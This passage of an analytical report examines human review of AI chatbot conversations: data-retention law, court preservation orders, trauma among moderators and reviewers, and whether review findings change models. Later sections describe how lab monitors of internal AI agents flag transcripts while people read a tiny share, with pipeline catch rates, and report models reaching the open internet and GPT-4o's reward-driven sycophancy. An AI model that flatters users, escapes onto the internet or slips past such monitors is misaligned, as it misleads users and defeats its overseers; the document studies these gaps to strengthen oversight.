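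In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation's duty to tell people who may receive their data applies when it collects the data, and depends on whether the organisation itself, rather than the recipient, can identify them. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told people that Deloitte might receive them. The court rejected an argument similar to one OpenAI might make, that it had no duty to mention Project Lily's contractors because they can't identify anyone.

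Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell its users before it passed anything on. The ruling supports that, though it concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions. The ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI told them enough. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each firm, so OpenAI could argue that "service providers" covers the contractors. Given the duty to be clear, that defence seems weak to me, because most people would take a service provider to be a company that runs servers.

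Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

Storage limitation sets no fixed number of days, so a provider may keep a flagged conversation for two years if it can show that it needs to. It could probably show this for a confirmed threat. Once a reviewer decides that a flagged conversation is part of a novel, the original reason for keeping it is mostly gone, and the provider would need another, such as checking the reviewer's work.

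European users may also be able to find out when and why someone read their chats. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a Finnish bank's customer was entitled to the dates and purposes of employees' searches of his records but not, in general, to the employees' names. The same reasoning should apply to a request from a ChatGPT user in Europe.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

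A court can order a provider to keep conversations it had promised to delete. On May 13, 2025, in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The Times hoped to find users who had tried to get around its paywall by asking ChatGPT to reproduce its articles, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

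SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped erasing chats that users deleted and had begun keeping many of the requests developers sent through its API. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI told other users that their choices about training still applied, but in June 2025 they could not make it erase a chat.

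OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. By then OpenAI and the New York Times were also arguing about a sample of 20 million conversations that the Times wanted to search. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) presented the demand as an attack on its users. The Times replied that nobody's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered OpenAI to anonymise the sample and had restricted who could use it. In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to hand over the sample.

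OpenAI's privacy objection was reasonable, even though the company also had an obvious interest in withholding evidence from a company that was suing it. Even if anonymisation left someone recognisable in only one conversation in a thousand, the sample would contain 20,000 such conversations. The court's restrictions make misuse much less likely, but the lawyers and experts who search the sample can still read those conversations.

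In July 2025, Sam Altman said that if someone discusses their most sensitive concerns with ChatGPT and a lawsuit follows, OpenAI could have to produce the conversation (Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). A company can fully protect a conversation from such a demand only by not keeping the text.

### Better context against wider exposure

Keeping records longer gives reviewers more context and can also benefit users. A wrongly banned user has a better chance on appeal if the conversation still exists, and an auditor can recheck dismissed cases only if the records do too. With a strict 30-day limit, OpenAI would have had only about a twelfth of the flagged messages that Canada's AI minister asked it to reassess.

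But the number of conversations at risk grows in proportion to how long a provider keeps them. A provider that flags 10,000 conversations a day would hold 300,000 at any time if it deleted them after 30 days, and 7.3 million if it kept them for two years. At the 12% precision of the earlier suicide example, about 6.4 million of the 7.3 million would be false alarms. A hacker who copied the two-year archive would get all 7.3 million, and a subpoena could cover two years of conversations instead of one month.

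A provider could avoid much of this by basing the retention period on the reviewer's decision. Suppose people read all 10,000 conversations flagged each day and dismiss 80%. The provider keeps confirmed cases for two years and deletes dismissed ones after 60 days, except for a random 1% that it keeps for audits. It would then hold about 2 million conversations instead of 7.3 million.

Some dismissed chats would turn out to have been early signs of real danger after the provider had deleted them. This loss is limited, because a user who is still dangerous after 60 days may well write something else that triggers a flag, although the next reviewer would have less context. The few cases in which the old text would change the decision don't seem to justify keeping everyone's dismissed chats for two years.

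### Redaction, access logs and aggregate analysis

Removing names works less well in safety review than in Project Lily, because a name can be the most important evidence. "I'm going to kill Mark at the depot on Friday" identifies a victim, a place and a time. If a filter deletes all three, it leaves a message that could be an outburst about anyone.

Consistent labels would preserve more of the meaning. If the software replaced Mark with "Person A" in every conversation, a reviewer could see that the user had been angry with the same man for three weeks without learning who he was. The provider could restore the names only if the reviewer escalated the case. But the labels would have to work across separate chats, and a mistake could make two people look like one or make a single threat look like several vague ones.

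A provider can also limit how much a reviewer sees at first. Suppose 1,000 flagged conversations have 200 messages each. If reviewers start with the 20 messages around the flag and open the rest only in the 30% of cases that remain unclear, they read 74,000 messages instead of 200,000. They would miss some cases where the nearby messages look harmless but the full conversation doesn't, so the provider should use planted cases to measure how many they miss.

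Access logs can deter employees from looking up a former partner or a celebrity, if someone checks the logs. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content, limits access to people who need it, and trains them in privacy. Logs don't limit reading that the company has authorised, and they wouldn't show that a contractor had photographed a screen.

Users would benefit more from these logs if they could see some of their contents. OpenAI could publish how many conversations people opened each year for each of its four permitted reasons. After closing an investigation, it could also tell a user that someone had read a particular chat. Unlike the yearly totals, these notices could warn an attacker or upset an already vulnerable user whose suicide flag was dismissed. OpenAI would need to delay or withhold any notice that might warn an attacker.

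Aggregate analysis lets a company study many conversations without having people read them. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group while leaving out private details, and the tool hides groups that contain too few users. Analysts can see, for example, that many people are asking about a new kind of fraud.

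This tool is well suited to finding new forms of misuse and estimating how common they are. It can't replace a reviewer in an emergency, because it is designed to hide the individual the reviewer would need to find. It also leaves out small groups, including a single person planning an attack.

Aggregate analysis wouldn't replace Project Lily either, since contractors need actual prompts to rate replies. But OpenAI doesn't need prompts from every user. If it asked users plainly whether a person could read their chats, and only one in a thousand agreed, it would still have about a million volunteers. The volunteers might write about different things from other users, and probably less about their secrets. OpenAI could fill some of that gap by paying people to write realistic prompts on sensitive subjects. Safety review can't rely on consent, because a user who is planning to hurt someone would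 refuse.

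## Harm to the people who read disturbing material

Reviewers who check flagged conversations before anyone calls the police must read about suicide, abuse and violence for a living. Repeated exposure to other people's suffering can cause secondary trauma. Its symptoms, such as unwanted memories, poor sleep and emotional numbness, resemble those of people who lived through the events.

Researchers have hardly studied people who review chatbot conversations. Most of the evidence comes from workers who labelled text for OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, and from social media moderators.

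### The labellers in Kenya

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. OpenAI needed examples labelled by people to train a classifier to recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. About three dozen workers read the passages, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several of its findings.

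| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, with one-to-one sessions refused to one worker | Individual and group sessions available at any time |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to more than 1,000. If they averaged 500, reading 250 of them at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would take almost nine hours, not counting the time to label them. Reading 70 would take under two and a half hours. The workers' upper figure of 250 is therefore plausible only if most passages were short or people skimmed them.

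Workers could also earn commission for speed and accuracy. LADbible points out in its retelling that this gave them a reason to read more of the material. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, a rate that Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

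All four workers told Perrigo that the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading about a man abusing a dog in front of a child. *It's destroyed me completely* (Rowe, 2023) reports that Mophat Okinyi, who also worked on the project, said he had read up to 700 passages a day and that the work had changed him so much that his pregnant wife left him. Some labellers therefore attributed serious harm to text alone, but their accounts don't establish how common such harm was, since nobody appears to have assessed the whole team before and after the project.

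The exposure was fairly short. OpenAI's three contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at the agreed rate, or about ten weeks of full-time work for each of 36 people. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. Some of those images were illegal in the United States. As a result of the early end, some labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs.

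### Moderators in court

Social media moderators have done similar work for longer and in much larger numbers. Selena Scola, who reviewed posts for Facebook through a contractor, sued the company in 2018, saying the job had given her post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states (Newton, 2020, *Facebook will pay $52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD on the job*).

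Each moderator was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The average was about $4,600 a person before legal fees. The lawyers thought as many as half of the moderators might qualify for extra payments, but this was a forecast of claims, not a medical finding. Facebook also agreed to show videos in black and white with the sound off by default and to provide weekly sessions with a mental health professional.

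Litigation in Kenya led to diagnoses of PTSD among Facebook moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama's Nairobi office, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022. In a separate case, 185 moderators sued over their working conditions and the loss of their jobs. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of them. The Guardian's *More than 140 Kenya Facebook moderators diagnosed with severe PTSD* (2024) reports that he found severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the person had left the job.

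Refusals to take part can't explain the result. Even if none of the 41 claimants whom Kanyanya did not assess had severe symptoms, the share among all 185 would still be about 63%. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological injury are more likely to be injured than their colleagues, and they have a financial reason to report symptoms. Kanyanya also had no comparison group of Nairobi office workers with similar pay and insecure jobs. His findings are good evidence that many of these claimants were ill, but much weaker evidence about how many moderators become ill.

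Meta declined to discuss the medical reports but told the Guardian it took reviewers' wellbeing seriously. It said its contracts required counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare, and that reviewers could blur images, mute sound and view material in black and white. Reviewers may still be unable to use such support if a contractor's targets leave them no time, as workers on Sama's OpenAI project described.

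### What surveys can establish

Surveys can include moderators who have not filed lawsuits. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) used standard questionnaires and found that moderators who saw distressing material more often also reported more distress and secondary trauma. The relationship was weaker among those with supportive colleagues.

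We would expect this kind of relationship if the material caused the harm. But the survey measured everybody only once, so it can't rule out that distressed people remember more of the bad material, or that companies assign the worst queues to staff with the least power to refuse them. Following new moderators from their first day would separate these explanations. It would also include people who quit because of the work, whom a survey of current staff leaves out.

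Low response rates can badly distort estimates of how common symptoms are. Suppose a fifth of a company's moderators answer a survey, and 30% of those who answer have severe symptoms. The true share among all moderators could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on how many of those who did not answer have severe symptoms. If moderators with severe symptoms were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 18%.

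Emergency dispatchers are a useful comparison because, like chat reviewers, they deal with people in danger whom they can't see. *Duty-related trauma exposure in 911 telecommunicators* (Pierce and Lilly, 2012) surveyed 171 American dispatchers and found symptoms severe enough for a PTSD diagnosis in 3.5%. *Psychological Inflexibility and Psychopathology in 9-1-1 Telecommunicators* (Lilly and Allen, 2015) surveyed more than 800 and found probable PTSD in roughly one in five. Because the estimates vary so much within one occupation, applying either figure to chat reviewers would be a mistake.

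### OpenAI's reviewers

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is the best-known account of the people who read flagged chats. It describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A former member, called Sarah in the story, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. The woman arrested in Florida also called her chats with Claude a diary.

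OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Someone who is good at tracing fake accounts may not have the training or the desire to read suicidal messages all day.

In the earlier suicide example, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation reads 96 in an eight-hour day. If 12% of the flags are real, about 11 conversations a day, or about 2,600 in a working year, come from people at risk. A reviewer who recognises 80% of real cases would wrongly dismiss more than 500 of these people a year, without knowing which ones.

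A backlog makes the harm to reviewers worse. When a reviewer opens a message days after it was written, the crisis may have passed or the user may be dead. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the delay but expose more people to the material.

### How reading could cause injury

Psychiatrists accept that a person can develop PTSD without being present at a traumatic event. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, counts repeated or extreme exposure to the details of such events as a possible cause, such as when police officers repeatedly hear details of child abuse. It excludes exposure through electronic media unless it is part of someone's job, so it could cover a chat reviewer but not a person who watches violent videos outside work.

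Intrusive memories are the best-studied part of the process. In laboratory experiments, healthy volunteers who watch distressing films often have involuntary images of them over the following days. Words can have the same effect. In *I see what you're saying* (Krans, Näring and colleagues, 2010), volunteers who listened to an account of a traumatic event developed intrusive images of the scenes it described. This makes the Sama worker's recurring visions easier to understand, although a brief experiment can't show how long such images last after months of work.

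Numbness is harder to interpret. Researchers can use questionnaires on secondary trauma to measure how often workers report it. But a reviewer who feels little while reading a suicide note may be ill, or may have learned to keep a professional distance, as surgeons do. Numbness is more worrying if it continues at home, or if the reviewer starts to dismiss messages that would once have seemed alarming. Dismissing such messages would also endanger users, and a provider that saw this in a reviewer's decisions could easily mistake it for fatigue.

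Reviewers may also suffer because they can't act on what they read. They usually can't answer a plea for help, and they can't call the police about a threat without the company's approval. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting distress of taking part in, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's values. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* recounts OpenAI's debate over whether to report the Tumbler Ridge user. Reviewers who had urged the company to do so would be at clear risk of moral injury after the shooting.

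No published study seems to have measured moral injury in chat reviewers, so this part of the explanation relies on testimony and comparison with other jobs. The comparison with dispatchers suggests that chat reviewers could suffer more from moral injury, because a dispatcher can keep the caller talking and send an ambulance, while a reviewer at OpenAI can at most approve a short notice to a parent or trusted contact, or escalate a threat to colleagues.

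### Long conversations and single images

Most moderators in the lawsuits and surveys looked at posts, pictures or videos, often for only seconds or minutes each. No study appears to have compared the effects of such material with those of long private chats, which could reasonably be argued to be less harmful or more harmful.

A written description of a killing leaves out much of what makes a video of one unbearable, such as the sound. Readers can also skip a paragraph, while viewers take in an image before they can look away. Most flagged chats are false alarms, so reviewers also spend much of the day reading chats from people such as novelists and angry customers.

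A reviewer who reads 200 messages from a suicidal user can learn the user's job, children's names and reasons for wanting to die. The reviewer may become attached to the user in a way that a video moderator doesn't to a stranger in a ten-second clip. The user may also still be alive and in danger, while the person in a widely shared video is often beyond help. If feeling responsible for someone harms reviewers more than seeing gore does, reviewing chats could be more harmful than moderating videos, even though it involves fewer horrific images.

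A provider could begin to answer the question by studying its own staff. It could give reviewers the same questionnaires before they started and every three months afterwards, record how many hours they spent on each kind of material, and keep contacting people who left. An outside researcher would have to hold the answers, because few employees would tell their manager that they were no longer coping.

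### Blurring, greyscale and better breaks

Researchers have tested several ways of making disturbing images easier to review. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) tried greyscale and blurring with working reviewers, and measured their mood, the quality of their decisions and the time they took. Greyscale significantly changed the emotional impact of the work. Reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with.

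Das, Dang and Lease (2020) got around that difficulty by letting people reveal parts of a blurred image. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, they tested six designs with workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact of the images without making workers slower or less accurate. The tasks were short and the workers were not full-time moderators, so although the study shows that the tools can make short periods of reviewing less unpleasant, it does not show that they prevent illness in people who do this work for a long time.

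Neither blurring nor greyscale transfers directly to text, because blurring makes words unreadable and removing colour doesn't make them less upsetting. The nearest equivalent would be to hide graphic passages behind a short label, such as "describes an injury", and let reviewers open them if the decision depends on the details. A reviewer deciding whether a user is suicidal may not need to read a full account of childhood abuse. But the software would have to recognise which details matter, and the most graphic paragraph may include the suicide method the user plans to use.

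One experiment, *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022), did use text. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, and some of them saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little to help. People felt worse the longer they moderated, which probably cancelled out most of any benefit. A provider should therefore be sceptical of wellness schemes that improve breaks without reducing the amount of reading.

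What people do after exposure might matter more. *Can Playing the Computer Game "Tetris" Reduce the Build-Up of Flashbacks for Trauma?* (Holmes, James and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which 40 volunteers watched a distressing film and half of them played Tetris for ten minutes, starting half an hour later. The players had fewer flashbacks over the next week. The proposed explanation is that the game occupies the visual memory that the brain would otherwise use to store the scenes. It would be cheap to try with reviewers, but the result may not apply to people who read disturbing chats all day instead of watching a single film.

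### Limits on exposure, and counselling

Providers could instead have each person read less. In the suicide example, 24 full-time reviewers could handle the flags from a million users. Limiting each person to four hours of reading a day would raise that number to 48. Whether the limit prevented any illness would depend on how risk rises with exposure, which nobody seems to have measured for this work.

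Suppose a provider has 24 reviewers who read for eight hours a day, and each has a 20% risk of becoming ill. If it halves their hours and doubles the staff to 48, and the risk to each person also halves, an average of 4.8 reviewers still become ill, and the harm is only spread among more people. If the risk instead falls to 4%, the average falls to 1.9. Uncertainty about how much the risk would fall is not a good reason to have people read all day, since shorter shifts also reduce fatigue and the harm to any one person.

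Some safeguards against mistakes expose reviewers to more disturbing material. A second reader halves the chance of certain errors, but another person then has to read the same conversation. Planted test cases add disturbing text to the queue, and reviewers can't take comfort in knowing that a suicidal user was invented until after they have made their decision. A provider could limit both safeguards to the decisions where an error would be most serious.

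Counselling has wide support, but no controlled trial among content moderators appears to have measured its effect on both their health and their accuracy. Evidence from other settings is a reason to choose the type of counselling carefully. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevented PTSD, and advised against making such sessions compulsory. Continuing, confidential therapy is a different treatment. Reviewers would also need time for it that doesn't count against their targets. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) found that Facebook moderators in Phoenix got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day.

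### Letting an AI model read first

AI summaries look like the most promising protection for people who review text, because a model can turn a long, graphic conversation into a few neutral sentences. No published trial seems to have tested whether the summaries improve reviewers' health or how they affect reviewers' decisions.

Suppose that 1,000 flagged conversations include 120 from people at real risk. Reviewers read a summary of each conversation and dismiss 600 as harmless, so they read only the other 400 in full. If the summaries omit the message that shows the risk in 5% of the 120 real cases, and reviewers dismiss those cases, six people at risk get no further attention.

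The reviewers' reading falls by 60%, but nearly all of what they skip is harmless, and they still open 114 of the 120 real cases. Under this arrangement, summaries save working time but spare reviewers little of the distressing material. A provider that used the saved time to give each reviewer more cases would make the job worse. A more precise classifier would also make it worse. If half the flags were real instead of 12%, a reviewer who read 96 chats a day would read chats from 48 people at risk instead of 11.

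Summaries would protect reviewers more if they replaced the full conversations in the worst cases. When a user has clearly stated a plan to die, a reviewer may need only the summary and two or three quoted messages to approve an alert. The full conversation matters most in ambiguous cases, where a summary is also most likely to mislead. A provider could test this by having one group of reviewers start with summaries and another with full conversations, then comparing their distress scores and their decisions on cases with known answers.

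### Confidentiality

Contracts often make it harder for reviewers to get help from people they trust. The moderators in *The Trauma Floor* had signed agreements not to discuss their work for Facebook, and some felt cut off from friends and family as a result. The companies said secrecy protected users' personal information and moderators from people angry about their decisions.

Both reasons are sound, and the first is even stronger for private chats than for posts. But neither justifies stopping a reviewer from telling a partner, "I read about suicide all day and I'm not sleeping," which reveals nothing about any user. A contract could ban staff from disclosing names, quotations and identifying details, and expressly allow them to describe their hours, targets, symptoms and support to relatives, doctors, unions and regulators. This would also help researchers, because much of what the public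 knows about this work comes from leaks, lawsuits and people who risk breaking their agreements.

Some employers have also used paperwork to shift responsibility. The consulting firm Accenture asked people who moderated YouTube videos to sign a statement that the work could give them PTSD, according to Newton's *YouTube moderators are being forced to sign a statement acknowledging the job can give them PTSD* (2020). Accenture said that it regularly updated the information it gave workers so that they understood the job. Applicants deserve that warning before they accept, but a signature is weak evidence of consent if the applicant badly needs the wage, and the employer still controls the length of the shift and the size of the queue.

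## Whether review findings change models and policies

A reviewer's decision to dismiss a flag or approve an alert affects one user, but the provider can also use these decisions to change how its software treats everybody else. If the provider doesn't, reviewers will keep reading the same false alarms, and the chatbot will keep giving the same bad answers.

### How a finding can take effect

Suppose reviewers notice that a violence classifier keeps flagging people who write crime fiction. The table lists what the provider could change in response and what evidence would show that the finding led to the change.

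| What changes | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels | Reviewers mark chats as "fiction", and engineers retrain the classifier | Error rates before and after, on the same set of chats |
| Flagging threshold | A chat needs a higher violence score to trigger a flag | The date of the change, with false alarms and missed cases at both settings |
| Written policy | The rules now tell reviewers how to treat threats by fictional characters | Dated versions of the rules, and the cases that prompted the revision |
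| Training data | The chatbot learns from examples in which it asks whether a threat is part of a story | A comparison of models trained with and without the examples |
| Model release | The company delays or withdraws a model that treats real threats as fiction | A record of the objection from before the decision, and of how managers responded |

Outsiders can usually see that a model or policy has changed, but not why. The timing of a change is weak evidence that review findings caused it, because providers change many things at once and hear from users, journalists and lawyers as well as reviewers. For example, OpenAI revised its criteria for police referrals but does not appear to have disclosed which cases prompted the revision.

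### A mental health coaching service

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has published an unusually detailed account of this process. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored 352,649 conversations over about ten months with an AI coach that its clients can use between therapy sessions.

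A separate model checks each message for signs of danger while the coach prepares its reply. If the model detects a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The therapist can also read the conversation, unlike a trusted contact in ChatGPT.

Another model rates every conversation on things such as empathy, safety and whether the coach simply agrees with the client. Clinical psychologists and social workers then read a subset. They prioritize conversations that set off the safety system, and read a larger share of those that were unusually long or were rated low. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

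The clinicians found that the safety system sent people to crisis resources when they described panic symptoms, and judged many of these interruptions unnecessary. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report fewer false alarms and no loss in the detection of real concerns in a later evaluation.

The clinicians also noticed that the coach took clients' side in disputes with other people. The team traced part of the problem to the coach's memory. As a client's version of a dispute built up over many turns, the coach increasingly adopted it. The company reduced the amount of earlier conversation the coach could see, and the coach's ratings improved for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily). Other findings led to changes in the system prompt.

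The memory change is a good example of what human reviewers can add, since a count of bad conversations would not have revealed the cause. But a coach that sees less of the conversation could forget something important that the client said an hour earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries do the opposite by giving ChatGPT more context. Scult and colleagues don't report whether the coach's other answers got worse.

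Their main figure for the monitoring is that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. They don't give the underlying rates. If the rates were 8% and 2%, clinicians would spend most of their time on false alarms. If they were 80% and 20%, a fifth of the unflagged conversations would be poor.

The ratio also doesn't show how many of the poor conversations the software catches. If it flags a share *q* of all conversations, and flagged ones are four times as likely to be poor, then:

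share of poor conversations flagged = 4*q* / (1 + 3*q*)

If the software flags 10% of conversations, it catches about 31% of the poor ones. To catch half, it would have to flag 20%. Scult and colleagues write that it captured "a substantial proportion" of the problems, but they don't give *q*, so readers can't check this.

The paper leaves unclear whether the clinicians saw the software's ratings before making their own. If they did, automation bias could have inflated the ratio. The paper also omits how many conversations they read, how often they agreed with one another, and how large the improvements were. The company kept refining its evaluation criteria, so a better score could partly result from a change in the criteria.

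Scult and colleagues also did not measure whether clients' health improved. They report that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, according to automated ratings. A sycophantic coach could do well on that measure, because people often sound happier after hearing that they are right. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their account is still good evidence that reviewers can find specific faults and prompt changes, but much weaker evidence about how many faults the reviewers missed.

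### Fifty transcripts a week

AI labs also review transcripts of the agents they use for their own research and engineering, but people read a far smaller share of these. AI models called monitors flag the transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the monitors that watch them.

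Pistillo and colleagues take the flag rate, one or two in every thousand transcripts, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The number of transcripts that people read comes from the company's August 2026 risk report. Pistillo and colleagues combine the flag rate with the weekly number of flags to estimate that agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million.

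That total is rough, and it doesn't cover everything Anthropic's agents do. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the monitors described in the August report checked 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents took with software tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic involving tools.

The 50 transcripts are also not a random sample. Software first filters out probable false alarms and summarises what remains. If the week's flags include five serious incidents and the filter keeps them all, reviewers will see all five. If there are 500, reviewers will see at most 50. So when reviewers find 50 serious incidents in a week, they can't tell whether they missed ten others or thousands.

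A random sample of flags would be better for estimating how common real incidents are. But if 1% of the 100,000 flags were real, a random 50 would include at least one of the 1,000 real incidents in only about 39% of weeks. If reviewers found nothing in the 2,600 flags they read over a year, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.12% of flags were real, which could still mean about 115 real incidents a week. A lab that wants to catch individual incidents should therefore keep reading the most suspicious transcripts, and also read a random sample to learn what the filter discards.

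Outsiders don't know how good the filter is. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

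This omission could matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filter keeps 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they read. The whole process then catches about 46% of attacks, less than half the monitor's rate.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is not very informative if employees noticed only obvious misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the company's internal coding transcripts went to further review.

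Human review can affect an agent's run while it is still in progress. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent producing it. If an incident generated 5,000 flags, reading them all at 50 a week would take almost two years. Anthropic would presumably move more staff to the task, but nobody has shown how much faster the review could go.

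Labs can also search old transcripts again. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its records for models that had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. One incident that happened in January was not found until August. People reading 50 transcripts a week would have read about 1,500 in those seven months. The search shows the value of keeping records, but an agent could do a lot of harm during such a long delay.

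Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Apollo has run similar tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company seems to have published a test of its human reviewers. These tests resemble the planted cases suggested for chat reviewers, but they are easier to run on agents' work because a false alarm could not send the police to a user's home. Reviewers may still read more carefully than usual if they suspect a test.

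### The warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT even though some employees who had tested it thought it flattered users too much. They were not reviewing users' flagged chats, but their experience is still useful evidence of what happens when human judgement conflicts with a company's metrics.

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. It tested several versions on a small share of users, who preferred one known internally as HH. They were also more likely to return to it every day, according to employees quoted in a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and used exaggerated language to validate users.

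OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account. It acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so managers had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable scores and user preferences. They chose to launch, and the update reached all users on April 25.

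Within days of the launch, users complained that ChatGPT was praising absurd ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The company traced the problem partly to a training reward it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn approval can learn to flatter. Adding more human judgements to training therefore doesn't always make a model safer, and a provider has to check which behaviour those judgements reward.

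The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a late-March version that Sam Altman also seemed to consider too sycophantic, since he described "the last couple of" updates that way. According to the Times, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give testers' impressions more weight, and block launches over issues such as deception or personality even when user metrics looked good.

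GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI changed the model's behaviour, but not that the testers' warning was the reason, because by then the company had also heard from angry users, researchers and journalists.

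OpenAI was still under commercial pressure in October, when Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's promise to listen to testers is therefore most likely to matter when a model is popular and its faults are hard to measure.

The company could show it kept the promise by naming a launch it delayed because testers objected, even though the metrics looked good. The public rarely hears about versions that testers stopped, so the April 2025 case may make testers look less influential than they are.

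### What the companies disclose

OpenAI says it strengthens its models, detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria in response to "observed usage", new risks and expert advice. That description would cover most of the changes in the first table. But OpenAI gives no example of a finding from a flagged chat, no dates for the changes and no error rates from before and after them.

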